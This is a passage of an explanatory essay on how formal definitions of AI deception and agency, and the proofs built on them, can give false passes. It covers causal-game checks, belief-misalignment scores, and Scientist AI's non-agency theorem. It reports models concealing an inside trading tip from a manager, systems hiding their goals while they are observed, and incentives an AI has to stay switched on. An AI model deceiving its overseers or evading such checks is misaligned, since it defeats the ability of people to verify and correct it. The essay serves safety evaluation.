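This repair works only if the diagram gives the payment its own variable. If the payment is included only in S's total score, the test can't hold it fixed, and S passes again. In a purer version of the case, a weak S doesn't mind an attack and defends only for the money. T's mistake is then a side effect, and people will disagree about whether S deceives T. A reviewer whose job is to protect T has little reason to settle that question.

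**(b) A belief that changes no decision in the model.** Suppose T has run out of ammunition, so it won't attack no matter what it learns. S is weak but defends anyway. A week later T, still convinced that S is strong, pays S for protection, as S intended. The model ends with the attack decision and leaves out the payment. Inside the model, T would have done the same after observing that S was weak, so T is like the man who never carries an umbrella. By the definition, T has no belief about S's strength, so clause 2 fails. Clause 1 also fails, because nothing S does can change T's decision.

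A false belief that changes no decision in the model is harmless only if the model contains every decision the belief will ever affect. A customer whose mortgage requires her to renew her home insurance will renew it whatever she believes, but if she wrongly thinks it covers floods, she may go without separate flood insurance or leave her furniture in the basement.

**(c) A proposition nobody listed.** Here T can see that S is weak, and it attacks a weak S unless it thinks help is coming. No help is coming, but S uses a little firewood to light extra campfires, which usually mean that help is near, so T holds back. All three clauses hold for the proposition "help is coming". T would have attacked had it observed that this was false, S would save the firewood if T were certain not to attack, and S knows that no help is coming. But the developer checked only the proposition "S is strong", about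 which T makes no mistake, so the check found no deception.

The developer could run the check on every proposition that the model can express. Five yes-or-no variables give 2⁵ = 32 possible states, and a proposition can be true in any subset of them, so there are 2³², or about 4.3 billion, propositions. A clever program could skip the many pointless ones, but it still could not check a proposition about something that isn't a variable in the model, and the model may not include a variable for the campfires.

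**(d) A different reference policy.** In the original war game, with no payment, the developer supplies "always retreat" as the reference policy instead of the honest one. With T held at "don't attack", always retreating earns 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 3 = 2.1, less than the 2.9 that S's current policy earns. S would not switch, so clause 1 fails. This assumes that the program compares whole policies, as the wording of the definition suggests. If it compared only what S does when weak, retreating would earn 3 instead of 2, and the check would catch S.

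Without random choices, S has three alternatives to always defending, and only the honest policy reveals the intention to deceive. Ward and colleagues allow a set of reference policies, any one of which can reveal an intention, so in a small game the developer can include them all. For a language model, someone has to choose a few. The shield also changes its reference policy as it runs, so after one mistake it compares later policies with a deceptive one.

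### What philosophers count as deception

*Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule, 2026) reports that 39% of the 18 papers in a review of deceptive algorithms in games gave no formal definition of deception. Philosophers, by contrast, have many. James Edwin Mahon lists seven competing definitions in *The Definition of Lying and Deception*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. On the traditional definition, to deceive is to intentionally cause someone to have a false belief that one knows or believes to be false. This doesn't require a lie. Bill Clinton's statement "There is no improper relationship" can be true and still deceive, if he wanted people to conclude that there had never been one. The flood answer has the same structure.

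Later definitions change one part at a time. In one example, Michael has no opinion about whether a bridge is safe but convinces Gertrude that it is, and it turns out to be dangerous. To count this as deception, the philosopher Thomas Carson requires only that the deceiver does not believe the claim, and clause 3 of the causal-game definition follows this version. Another version also counts causing someone to *persist* in a false belief. The war game counts as deception only with that addition, because the 0.9 probability alone would have led T to spare S without any signal.

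Even then, the war game is a debatable example of deception. If T knows that S always defends, T learns nothing from the defence and remains 90% confident that S is strong, which is the right level of confidence. S has withheld a truth more than planted a falsehood. Some philosophers call that deception, but Mahon's entry gives the reply that withholding a truth leaves a person ignorant, not mistaken. The behavioural test obscures this dispute because it counts T as believing that S is strong as soon as T acts on that 90% confidence.

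The philosophers' definitions mention no decision by T, no list of propositions and no reference policy, so cases (b), (c) and (d) are not problems for them. Whether they cover case (a) depends on whether misleading T has to be S's only reason for defending. The broadest definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy drops intention and so covers (a), but it also counts every honest mistake as deception. None of the seven can be used in a proof assistant yet, because "intentionally" and "believe" would first need formal definitions. The causal-game definition was an attempt to supply them.

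### Definitions that look at the effect

*AI Deception* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, defines deception without referring to intention, borrowing from the study of animal signals. A signal is deceptive if the receiver's action brings the sender an actual or potential gain, the action is a reasonable response to what the receiver believes, and that belief differs from the sender's. The payment in case (a) makes no difference under this definition, since S gains 2 from T's restraint whatever else it earns. Case (b) counts as deception if the evaluator includes the later payment, and the words "potential" and "long-term" in the definition give the evaluator reason to do so. Case (d) does not arise because the definition has no reference policy, although "gain" also implies a comparison with something.

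Oddly, the definition requires the receiver's belief to differ from the sender's, but not to be false. If S wrongly thinks it is weak and bluffs, T ends up with a true belief and still counts as deceived. The definition could also cover a lucky error, such as an invented citation that happens to please a user. Chen and colleagues exclude such errors by also testing whether the signal becomes more likely when it benefits the sender more, recurs in similar situations, and changes what the receiver does.

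Another approach is to measure the listener's beliefs directly. Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue from Language Models with Multi-Turn RL*, had language models hold conversations, for instance between a seller and a buyer about the features of a house. For each feature i, let fᵢ be 1 if the house has it and 0 if not, and let bᵢ be the buyer's confidence that it does. After n messages from the seller, the belief misalignment is

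$$\frac{1}{n}\left(\sum_i |f_i - b_i^{\text{after}}| - \sum_i |f_i - b_i^{\text{before}}|\right)$$

A positive score means the seller moved the buyer away from the truth. Twenty people rated 60 of the conversations for deception, and this score correlated with their ratings at 0.788, the highest of five measures. The next best measure reached 0.738, which is close for so few conversations.

This measure does badly on the war game. If T knows that S always defends, T's confidence that S is strong stays at 0.9, and S scores zero. If T instead trusts S and treats defending as a claim to be strong that is true 95% of the time, its confidence rises to about 0.994. A weak S then scores 0.094, but a strong S scores −0.094 because T has moved towards the truth. S is strong nine times as often as it is weak, so averaged over many rounds, an S that always defends appears to be informing T. An evaluator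 therefore has to look at the rounds with a weak S separately.

Cases (a) and (d) don't affect the score, because they don't change T's beliefs. Case (b) doesn't affect it either, as long as the evaluator asks T what it believes instead of watching what it does. The measure fails completely in case (c), because it covers only the listed features.

Abdulhai and colleagues also trained a model to keep its deception score low. They report that deception fell by 77.6% compared with an ordinary instruction-tuned model, from 0.49 to 0.11, while the task score fell from 0.53 to 0.40. Because they trained the model against the same measure they used to evaluate it, the 77.6% drop by itself can't show whether the model became more honest or started making misleading remarks about features outside the list instead.

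### Deception as a mechanism

Definitions based on effects have their own problem, which is that they can classify chance behavior as deceit. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) gives the example of a system whose behavior is decided by two coin flips. The first determines whether it will trade on inside information, and the second whether it will admit this to the user. A quarter of the time, the system trades and doesn't admit it. Those runs look like deceit on their own, but the second flip doesn't depend on the first or on what the user will think. Weighting the coins to make this result more common wouldn't make the system deceitful either.

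Shkolnikov therefore reserves "deceit" for an output that misrepresents what the system knows, where the system intends both to mislead the recipient and to achieve some objective, which may come from the prompt. To look for deceit in this sense, he varies what the recipient already knows. In a simulated trading firm, an AI trader that had used an inside tip had to report to its manager, Amy. When no money depended on the answer, Gemma 4's preference for concealing the tip was 33 percentage points stronger when Amy didn't already know about it than when she did, and Qwen 3.6's was 13 points stronger. The chance to mislead her therefore made a difference, but its size depended heavily on wording. With negatively phrased questions, the effect was only 8 points for Gemma and 1 point for Qwen. These results come from a single preprint by one author that tested two models, so they can't establish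 how general the effect is.

The same test can be applied to the war game by letting T see S's strength. T then attacks a weak S whatever S does, so a weak S gets 1 for retreating and 0 for defending, and it retreats. It had defended only because T could be misled, so the test detects the deception. In case (a), the informed T still attacks, but a weak S keeps defending because the payment of 1.1 exceeds the 1 it would get for retreating. Someone who checks only S's choice will see no change and judge S non-deceptive. Shkolnikov measures how strongly a model prefers an answer, and this does change. S gains 2.1 points by defending rather than retreating when T is uninformed, but only 0.1 when T is informed.

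The test also works for (b) if the evaluator runs it on S itself rather than on a model that omits the payment. It works for (d) because it uses no reference policy. It works for (c) only if the evaluator thinks of telling T that no help is coming, so the problem of the unlisted proposition remains.

Young (2025), in *Information-theoretic Distinctions Between Deception and Confusion*, instead varies whether anyone is watching. He wants to detect systems that hide their goals during evaluation, and the sign he uses is that their behaviour carries less information about the goal when it is observed. In the war game, if T couldn't see S's move, a weak S would retreat and a strong one would defend, so the move would carry about 0.47 bits about what S prefers to do. Under observation S always defends, so the move carries none. With the payment in case (a), a weak S defends whether or not T is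 watching, and the difference disappears.

A definition based on intention can pass an S that misleads T for mixed motives, as in case (a), while a definition based on effects can classify a pair of coins as deceptive. The first error is worse for the insurance reviewer, because a misleading answer is no better for the customer if a coin chose it, and rejecting the coins only rules out a product that nobody should want. Effects are therefore the better basis for a safety claim, even if intention is closer to the ordinary meaning of "deception". Because there are so few reliably labelled examples of AI deception, this kind of argument is more convincing than any measured error rate.

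In the table below, "yes" means the definition counts the case as deception. The philosophers' column uses the traditional definition with "persist" added and treats T's 90% confidence as a belief.

| Case | Causal-game check (Sahbane and colleagues) | Philosophers (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy) | Signalling (Chen and colleagues) | Belief misalignment (Abdulhai and colleagues) | Mechanism (Shkolnikov) |
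|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original war game, weak S | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only if T is trusting | Yes |
| (a) Payment for defending | No | Disputed | Yes | Only if T is trusting | Only if the evaluator measures strength of preference |
| (b) No decision changes in the model | No | Yes | If the later payment counts as a gain | Only if T is trusting | Yes, if tested on S itself |
| (c) Unlisted proposition | No | Yes | Yes | No | Only if the evaluator varies what T knows about it |
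| (d) Reference policy "always retreat" | No | Yes | Yes | Only if T is trusting | Yes |
| Two coins, user misled | No | No | Yes, until the three further tests | Yes | No |

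## Checking a proof of non-agency

Suppose the developer sends the insurance reviewer a second file, which proves that the assistant is not an agent. She has good reason to want such a proof, because a system that pursues a goal may find routes to it that nobody foresaw, and gathering resources and staying switched on help with many goals. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) wanted a formal definition of an agent because of dangers like these. *Discovering Agents* defines one as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world differently.

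The idea is that agents act for reasons. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit counts as an agent because it would choose another price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe doesn't count as one, because it wouldn't grow if the pipe were wider.

### The mouse and the cheese

In the main example, a mouse stands in the middle of a row of three squares and chooses to go left or right. The floor is icy, and with probability 0.25 the mouse slips the opposite way. The cheese is in the right-hand square with probability 0.9 and in the left-hand square otherwise. A mouse that chooses right can get the cheese by not slipping when the cheese is on the right, or by slipping when it is on the left:

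$$0.75 \times 0.9 + 0.25 \times 0.1 = 0.70$$

Choosing left works only 30% of the time, so the mouse goes right.

Now suppose the cheese moves, so that it is in the right-hand square with probability 0.1. Choosing right then works 30% of the time and choosing left 70%. A mouse that adapts will switch to left and still find the cheese 70% of the time. A second mouse, which learned to go right and can no longer learn, will keep going right and find it only 30% of the time. By the definition, the first mouse is an agent and the second is not. Before the cheese moved, nobody could have told them apart, because they made the same choice every time and found the cheese equally often.

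The experimenter keeps the changed odds in place for many rounds so that the mouse can learn about them. The experimenter can then run two further tests to find out what the mouse wants. In the first, the mouse's choice no longer affects where it ends up. An agent would then stop responding to changes in the cheese, which would show that it had been choosing for the consequences. In the second, getting the cheese no longer depends on the mouse's position. The mouse would then stop responding to changes in the ice, which would show that it wanted the position only as a means to the cheese.

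Kenton and colleagues give an algorithm that uses such experiments to label each variable in a model as a decision, a goal or neither. They prove that the labels are correct under five assumptions, including that every agent chooses optimally. To prove non-agency, a developer can use the same condition in reverse, by proving that no change in the consequences of the system's actions would change its policy.

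That proof can produce a false pass if the list of changes is too short. Suppose the developer considers only lowering the probability that the cheese is on the right from 0.9 to 0.6. Choosing right still gets the cheese 55% of the time, so the adapting mouse keeps choosing right and looks as if it can't adapt. The same thing happens if the model leaves out the goal and everything that leads to it, because the mouse then has nothing to respond to.

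Kenton and colleagues also found a structure in which their algorithm misses an agent even when the model is complete. In an invented example of this structure, an executive sets the assistant's computing budget. She never reads individual answers, but she knows what kind of answers the assistant tends to give, and she spends more on an assistant that sells. The assistant can therefore change its budget through its general policy but not through any single answer. The algorithm holds the executive's rule fixed while it tests the assistant, so it would label the assistant's answers as chance events even if the assistant had adopted its policy to get a bigger budget.

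### Frozen policies

Many deployed AI systems resemble the frozen mouse. Kenton and colleagues write that a policy learned by reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) in general "won't be an agent according to our definition", because it no longer adapts after training ends. The training process is an agent, since it would have produced a different policy in a different world. They treat a thermostat the same way. If someone replaced the heater with a cooler, the thermostat would still switch the cooler on in a cold room. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the cooler, so the thermostat and its design process together form an agent.

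*Discovering Agents* admits that including the creation process may seem inconvenient, but does so because simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from whatever created them. The frozen mouse, for example, goes right because going right used to lead to cheese. In the comments on a LessWrong post of the same name, a critic asked whether a spinal reflex counts as a policy. One of the paper's authors replied that a reflex reflects "an agentic decision by evolution", and suggested a separate category of "proper agents", which can adapt without evolving or being trained again. The author called these thoughts half-developed.

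So the developer could correctly prove that a frozen assistant is not an agent. Whether this is a false pass depends on what the reviewer fears. An assistant that learned the flood answer because training rewarded renewals will keep giving it as long as customers respond as they did in training. If the reviewer fears that the assistant will pursue renewals at the customers' expense, the proof doesn't reassure her, and the assistant is a false pass. But if she fears that it will learn to get around new rules, the proof helps, because a truly frozen assistant can't learn a replacement for the flood answer when the company blocks it.

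However, a system can have frozen weights and still adapt. Suppose an experimenter trained a mouse with the cheese sometimes on the left and sometimes on the right, and a flag always marked the likelier side. After training, nothing in the mouse's brain changes, but the mouse still switches sides if the experimenter moves the cheese and the flag together. A language model can get much more informative signals, such as a sentence in its instructions warning that customers now distrust vague answers. The developer therefore can't conclude that the system does not adapt just because its weights no longer change. Roman Leventov made the related objection in the LessWrong discussion that the method assumes policies change slowly, over many rounds, whereas an agent capable of reflection can change its policy after a single event.

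### Where the boundary goes

Suppose the assistant can answer in a vague style or a plain one. During training, 70% of customers renewed after a vague answer and 30% after a plain one. Then a newspaper exposes the practice, and the two rates swap. The outcome depends on what the developer counts as the system.

| What counts as the system | After the figures swap | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The network alone, answering one question at a time | It goes on giving vague answers | Not an agent |
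| The network with a memory file and a tool that looks up renewals | It switches to plain answers once it has seen enough results | Agent |
| The network with its training loop | The next round of training produces a network that gives plain answers | Agent |

All three rows describe the same weights. A developer who wants a proof will choose the first row, because the theorem is true only for that one. If the developer runs the network with a memory file, the reviewer can catch the problem by comparing the proof's model with the running system. The training loop is harder to deal with. The developer may run only the network, in which case the model matches what customers talk to but leaves out the process that gave the network its habits. The argument that an AI trained only to predict has no goals of its own raises the same difficulty.

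This problem has already affected a published safety analysis. A system that recommends content might push users towards extreme views, because people with extreme views are easier to predict and so easier to get clicks from. In 2021, Tom Everitt and colleagues proposed rewarding such a system for the clicks predicted by a model of the user, instead of for real clicks. In their diagram, changes in the user's opinions had no effect on the reward, so they concluded that the system had no incentive to change them. Kenton and colleagues, who include Everitt, later pointed out that this conclusion depends on where the user model comes from. If the developer trained it on past clicks, the model already reflects how recommendations change people, and the system's policy will adapt to that. Everitt and colleagues probably had another kind of user model in mind, but their diagram didn't show which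 kind.

Dividing a system into parts can hide a goal too. In a common design for reinforcement learning, a "critic" predicts the reward for each action and an "actor" uses those predictions to choose actions. If a diagram treats the actor as ordinary machinery, the standard analysis wrongly implies that the system isn't trying to influence the world or its reward. If the diagram treats the actor and critic together as one agent, the analysis shows that the system has an incentive to influence both.

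### Does frame dependence make every proof meaningless?

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that these difficulties are unavoidable. In their account, an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts to pursue it. They argue that judging whether a system meets any of these four conditions requires first making a choice that facts about the system don't determine.

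The choice of boundary is the easiest to see. When a person pokes something with a stick, the stick can count as part of the person or of the surroundings. With a neural network, the boundary might enclose every layer or only the last few, and moving it can change quantities such as the best policy.

A system must also be the source of its own actions. A bird that flaps its wings seems to pass this test, while a wall that falls when a wrecking ball hits it does not. Abel and colleagues rely on Kenton and colleagues for a precise version of the test, and its results depend on which variables are in the model. For example, a model might include a thermometer's blueprint, the finished thermometer, and whether its readings are correct. With all three included, the blueprint is a decision and correct readings are its goal. Leaving out only the blueprint makes the thermometer the decision, and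 leaving out only the readings makes it the goal.

Goals are a worse test of agency, because some goal fits any behaviour. A rock that rolls downhill could be said to have the goal of doing so. In inverse reinforcement learning, where researchers try to work out a system's rewards from its behaviour, a reward of zero for everything is consistent with whatever the system does. People therefore need a further principle, such as a preference for simple goals, to pick out the meaningful ones.

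Whether a policy is adaptive depends on what counts as a change. A policy that gives different answers to different questions is adaptive if any change in output counts, but fixed if only a change in its rule counts. The mouse with the flag is an example.

Abel and colleagues call their argument purely philosophical and leave a formal proof to later work. They make a good case that every verdict about agency needs a frame. They also call the choice of frame arbitrary, but that doesn't follow, because two frames can both be plausible in general while only one suits a particular purpose. For example, speed also depends on a frame, but speed limits work because everyone measures speed relative to the road.

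If Abel and colleagues are right, nearly every system is an agent in some frames and not in others, so a developer has little hope of proving that a system is a non-agent in every frame. A proof that it is a non-agent in some frame is worth very little, because the developer can try frames until one works. A proof can still be useful if the reviewer names the frames before the developer starts. She might require one proof whose boundary includes everything that runs when a customer calls, and a second whose boundary includes the training loop. She might also require that the variables include renewals, and that any change in the system's answers after a change in what sells count as adaptation.

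In the LessWrong discussion, one *Discovering Agents* author said they expected that merging variables into coarser ones would change how many agents a model contains and which variables count as decisions, but not whether it contains any agent at all. They had no results to support this. If they are right, a proof that there is no agent anywhere, even with the training loop included, would depend less on the frame.

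### Looking inside the system

Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, object that frame dependence makes agency a property of the observer's perspective, and no longer an objective feature of the system. They prefer to look at how a system processes information. A Class I system reacts to its input and has no memory. A Class II system has a memory but follows fixed rules. In a Class III system, the rules themselves change with the system's own past activity:

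$$R_t = T_t(I_t) + \varepsilon_t, \qquad T_{t+1} = G(T_t, R_t)$$

Here I is the input, R is the response, ε is random noise, T is the current rule, and G is the rule for updating T. Kagan and colleagues propose that only Class III systems can be agents, though not all of them are. Under this proposal, a developer who wants a proof of non-agency only has to prove that the rules never change.

But this proposal also depends on a frame. G never changes, so someone could treat T as part of the system's memory and call the whole thing a Class II system with the fixed rule G. The modeller chooses whether a quantity counts as a rule or as memory. The proposal also gives a false pass to the frozen assistant that learned to sell renewals with vague answers, because that assistant's rules are fixed.

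In *Active Inference Agency Formalization, Metrics, and Convergence Assessments*, Kapelko (2026) measures agency as closeness to an ideal that combines curiosity (seeking out situations that the system predicts badly) with empowerment (having many actions with predictable results). An assistant that wanted only renewals, and neither explored nor tried to gain more options, could be far from this ideal and so be a false pass. Kapelko concedes that the definition rests on "rather weak formal grounds", and the paper is much less developed than the others.

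### Measuring goals from behaviour

An older approach needs no access to the inside of the system. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, compare two ways to describe what a system does. A device description gives an output for each situation. An agent description gives a goal, and assumes that the system usually takes the best action for reaching it. Let M_d and M_g be the probabilities that the two kinds of description give to the observed behaviour. An observer who starts out undecided should then conclude that

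$$P(\text{agent} \mid \text{behaviour}) = \frac{M_g}{M_g + M_d}$$

The laws of motion predict a falling stone's path better than "it wants to reach the ground" does. A thermostat is a borderline case, because describing it as a device is about as simple as describing it as an agent. The policy network of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, is a fixed function from board positions to moves. Orseau and colleagues would still lean towards calling it an agent, because "it wants to win at Go" is much shorter than the huge list of numbers needed to describe it as a device.

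If the mouse faces the same choice n times and always goes right, the formulas from their grid-world experiments give this behaviour a probability of 1/(n+1) under both descriptions. The observer therefore stays at 50% between them, however many times the mouse repeats the choice. This supports Kenton and colleagues' objection that the approach fails when a system has only a few possible behaviours.

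The approach works better in a maze. Suppose the mouse passes each of ten junctions ten times, with two ways to turn at each, and always turns towards the cheese. The device description must be fitted to each junction separately, and it gives this behaviour a probability of (1/11)¹⁰, or about 4 × 10⁻¹¹. The agent description depends only on the goal and gives the same behaviour a probability of 1/101. The observer is then almost certain that the mouse is an agent, even if it learned the turns by rote and would keep making them after someone removed the cheese.

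Suppose the mouse is looking for water, but the observer has listed cheese as the only possible goal. If the routes to water and to cheese agree at five of the ten junctions, the agent description gives the mouse's behaviour a probability of about 10⁻³¹. The device description still gives it 4 × 10⁻¹¹, so the observer concludes with near certainty that the mouse is a device. This is a false pass, and it happens because the list omits the mouse's actual goal, just as the list in the war game omitted a proposition.

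A longer list of goals helps, and in theory it could contain every goal that a computer can represent, with less weight on goals that take longer to write down. The verdict then depends on how heavily the observer penalises length. Orseau and colleagues note that if device descriptions are also penalised for computing time, almost everything may look like an agent, because the agent description isn't penalised for the time spent planning. They suggest doubling the length penalty on goals, from 2^(−ℓ) to 2^(−2ℓ) for a goal of ℓ bits. A goal of 100 bits then loses another factor of 2¹⁰⁰, which could easily change the verdict from agent to device.

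Kenton and colleagues also object that this approach might classify the rock in the pipe as an agent, because it is based only on the rock's actual behavior. That seems unlikely for a rock, since "it stays where it is" is at least as short a description as "it wants to stop the water". The objection is stronger for a complicated device that is optimal by accident. But wrongly classifying such a device as an agent would only leave the developer without a proof, and wouldn't put a customer at risk.

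Matt MacDermott, another of the authors of *Discovering Agents*, and others proposed a related measure in 2024, called maximum entropy goal-directedness. It is the improvement in an observer's predictions from assuming that the system favours actions with a higher expected score, compared with guessing at random. For one choice among k options and a score U, it is

$$\max_\beta \; \mathbb{E}\left[\log_2 \pi_\beta(a)\right] + \log_2 k, \qquad \pi_\beta(a) \propto e^{\beta\,\mathbb{E}[U \mid a]}$$

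The first average is over the system's actual choices, and β is how strongly the imagined chooser favours high scores. A mouse that always goes right when the cheese is probably there gets 1 bit, the maximum for a choice between two options, while a mouse that chooses at random gets 0. So this measure gives a definite result for the single choice that left Orseau's observer at 50%. However, the frozen mouse also gets 1 bit until the cheese moves, and the water-seeking mouse gets about 0 if the evaluator only considers a score for cheese. As with the other behavioural measure, an agent can wrongly pass as a non-agent when the evaluator never tried its goal.

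### How much behaviour can reveal

An evaluator who knows a system's goal may still be unable to predict what it will do in a new setting. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) calculates how large this uncertainty is for a system that chooses optimally according to its own model of the world. In the paper's example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments, A and B, and has learned exactly how each affects patients' blood pressure and the outcome. The hospital then wants to use it for patients who take a second drug that holds their blood pressure at the better level.

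Bellot and colleagues construct two models of the world that fit all the observations. The first predicts that treatment A will succeed for 20% of the new patients and treatment B for 80%. The second predicts 80% for A and 40% for B. An AI with the first model would choose B and an AI with the second would choose A, though nothing in their past behaviour distinguishes them.

The observations do limit the AI's estimate of B's advantage over A to between −0.4 and 0.8. The width of this range, 1.2, is twice the proportion (60%) of earlier patients whose blood pressure was not already at the better level. If that proportion had been only 5%, the width would have been 0.1, and the evaluator could probably have predicted the choice. So past behaviour is a good guide to situations like those already observed, but a poor one to rare situations.

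A proof can avoid some of this uncertainty because the prover works from the system's code. The two mice behaved identically until the cheese moved, but their code would show which of them can still learn. This helps only if the formal definition covers what the system would do under changed conditions. If it covers only what the system did in a particular set of tests, even a flawless proof can't distinguish the two mice.

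## A current case: the argument that a predictor has no goals of its own

A developer can also argue that a system is not an agent because of how it was trained. If nothing in training favoured one outcome in the world over another, nothing would have led the system to acquire a goal. The most developed argument of this kind concerns Scientist AI, a design from LawZero, a nonprofit whose research the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio leads. Its core is a predictor, which receives statements and returns probabilities. Wiblin, summarising an interview with Bengio, compares it to a weather model, which has no preference about the weather.

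*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives the formal version of the argument. Suppose the insurance developer wants to use such a predictor as a guardrail that checks each answer before the assistant sends it, and he gives the reviewer this paper as his proof that the guardrail has no goals of its own.

### From raw text to a guarded answer

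Ordinary language models learn to continue human text, so they may pick up the goals of the people who wrote it. Bengio and colleagues would first rewrite the training data to separate facts from claims. If a brochure states that a policy covers all water damage, the dataset records only that the company printed this sentence in a certain year. The predictor has to estimate whether the claim is true. Only direct measurements, the outputs of executed programs and proven statements enter the dataset as facts.

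Training then pushes the predictor, Q, towards a Bayesian posterior. This starts from a prior P₀, which gives a probability to every possible causal explanation of the world, and reweights the explanations by how well they account for the dataset Dₙ:

$$P_n(\cdot) = P_0(\cdot \mid D_n)$$

For a statement y in a context x, the correct output is Pₙ(y | x). The set of explanations is too large to compute this exactly, so a neural network approximates it. A second component, the Explainer, proposes intermediate statements that might account for the data, and Q gives each a probability. Whenever a record contains a claim, the Explainer must include the question of whether the claim is true.

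Ordinary program code, called the scaffold, decides what to release. It uses Q to estimate how much releasing an answer, rather than withholding it, would raise the log-odds of a specified harm. (The log-odds of a probability p, written logit p, are ln(p/(1 − p)).) If the increase reaches a threshold α, the scaffold withholds the answer. In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, a user asks whether certain steps will produce at least 5 grams of a deadly toxin. The predictor puts the probability at 55%, then estimates a 30% chance that releasing this figure would cause harm, so the user gets no prediction.

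### The terms of the claim

Bengio and colleagues call a predictor honest if its answers depend only on the prior, the range of explanations and the data, and not on any preference about what they will cause. An honest predictor can still be wrong. A disinterested predictor has no stake in the outcomes its predictions cause.

Disinterest is supposed to come from consequence-invariant training, in which no part of the objective, the update rule or the rule for choosing among saved versions may favour a predictor because of the actual, predicted or desired effects of deploying its answers. LawZero illustrates the danger with a footballer on the Brazilian team who has to predict how Brazil will do in the World Cup. He can ensure he is right by predicting a defeat and throwing the game. Rubi and Johannes likewise warn in *Underspecification of Oracle AI* that an AI that only answers questions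 can still manipulate the world through its answers. But a predictor that learns from a fixed set of past records gains nothing by influencing events, because the records stay the same. It can still learn to forecast the effects of its answers, and the guardrail relies on those forecasts.

The harmful event H is any statement that the designers choose, such as "a customer suffers an uninsured flood loss". Let γ_Q be the policy of releasing Q's answers through the guardrail. The residual risk of Q is

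$$a_H(Q) = \Big[\operatorname{logit} P_n\big(H \mid \text{do}(\gamma_Q)\big) - \operatorname{logit} P_n\big(H \mid \text{do}(\text{release nothing})\big)\Big]_+$$

Here "do" means that someone puts the policy into effect, and the plus sign sets negative values to zero. A predictor is dangerous if a_H(Q) exceeds A_safe, a limit the designers also choose. Both probabilities come from the posterior Pₙ, so they may differ from the real chances of harm.

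### A short theorem

The loss is the penalty that training puts on Q's distance from Pₙ. Bengio and colleagues sort all possible predictors into bands of similar loss. Training starts from a network with random weights, and in each band some fraction of these random networks is dangerous. R_shell is the largest such fraction in any band, and C_bad is a limit on how many times larger training can make the fraction within a band. If A is the set of dangerous predictors and νₜ(A) is the probability that training has produced one by step t, the main theorem is

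$$\nu_t(A) \le C_{\text{bad}} \, R_{\text{shell}}$$

The proof takes one line. The probability of a dangerous predictor is an average of the dangerous fractions in the bands B, weighted by how likely training is to be in each band:

$$\nu_t(A) = \sum_B \nu_t(A \mid B)\,\nu_t(B) \le C_{\text{bad}} R_{\text{shell}} \sum_B \nu_t(B) = C_{\text{bad}} R_{\text{shell}}$$

The theorem assumes that some finite C_bad exists, and that training never reaches predictors that had zero probability at the start. With a finite number of bands, the second assumption implies the first, because C_bad can equal 1 divided by the smallest nonzero dangerous fraction in any band. But with that value, C_bad × R_shell is at least 1, and since no probability is greater than 1, the theorem gives the reviewer no information.

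The strength of the guarantee therefore depends on how large the two numbers are. If R_shell is one in a billion and C_bad is 1,000, the chance of a dangerous predictor is at most one in a million. If C_bad is instead a billion, the theorem allows any chance at all. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that neither number can be computed directly in practice. LawZero's press release, *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), describes the chance as "extremely small" under clearly stated conditions, one of which is that C_bad × R_shell is extremely small.

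### Why dangerous predictors might be rare

Bengio and colleagues restrict the argument to harms that need many errors or very large ones. In their example, the predictor guards a mental-health chatbot, and H is severe harm to a group of initially healthy users. Suppose there are 100 users, and that harming each one takes 100 messages that the guardrail wrongly judges safe. If 1% of predictors misjudge any given message and the errors are independent, the fraction that misjudges all 10,000 is

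$$(10^{-2})^{10{,}000} = 10^{-20{,}000}$$

The paper describes the 1% as illustrative and notes that the theorem doesn't need independence. But this tiny number does depend on independence, and a neural network doesn't learn each answer separately. Suppose one predictor in a million, at a given loss, has learned the general rule that a true sentence can't harm anyone. Such a predictor would approve the flood answer in all 10,000 conversations because of that single mistake. The dangerous fraction would then be at least one in a million, however many conversations the harm required.

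An appendix replaces independence with geometry. It treats a predictor's errors as a direction in a space with d dimensions, roughly one for each query, of which m matter to the harm. If every direction is equally likely, the harm-related queries account for an average share m/d of the squared error, and much larger shares are rare. If a predictor is dangerous only when this share is at least v, the dangerous fraction is at most

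$$\exp\left[-\frac{d}{2}\left(v \ln\frac{v}{m/d} + (1-v)\ln\frac{1-v}{1-m/d}\right)\right]$$

With a million queries, of which 10,000 matter, the average share is 1%. If danger requires a share of 10%, the fraction is at most about e^(−72,000). If it requires only 2%, the fraction is at most about e^(−1,957). Both are negligible, but the full bound also multiplies the fraction by factors for uneven starting weights, the number of different ways to cause the harm, and training. Bengio and colleagues expect the exponent for training to be on the order of m. If it is exactly m, training can multiply the fraction by e^(10,000). The bound is then still negligible in the 10% case, but in the 2% case it is far above 1, so it is useless. Nobody has measured which case is closer to the truth.

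Errors may also be more common in some directions than in others. According to the paper, the rarity can collapse if harm-related errors lie along "flat" directions, meaning changes to the predictor that barely affect its loss. The rule about true sentences could lie along a flat direction if few training questions concern misleading truths. The design therefore requires training to give substantial weight to questions about harm.

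Another difficulty is that random networks are almost always bad predictors, so they almost never fall in the low-loss bands that matter after successful training. A random network probably couldn't carry out a complex plan, but most random networks can't do other tasks either, so this doesn't show that dangerous predictors are rare among competent ones, as the theorem requires. Bengio and colleagues state this stronger claim explicitly. They suggest that other researchers search for dangerous predictors within narrow bands, which could refute the claim but could not establish it.

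### Whether training favours them

The argument for a small C_bad is that training contains no signal pointing towards dangerous predictors. Training can still favour some predictors over others with the same loss, because of features such as the slope and curvature of the loss. But those features would favour the dangerous predictors only through an accidental correlation.

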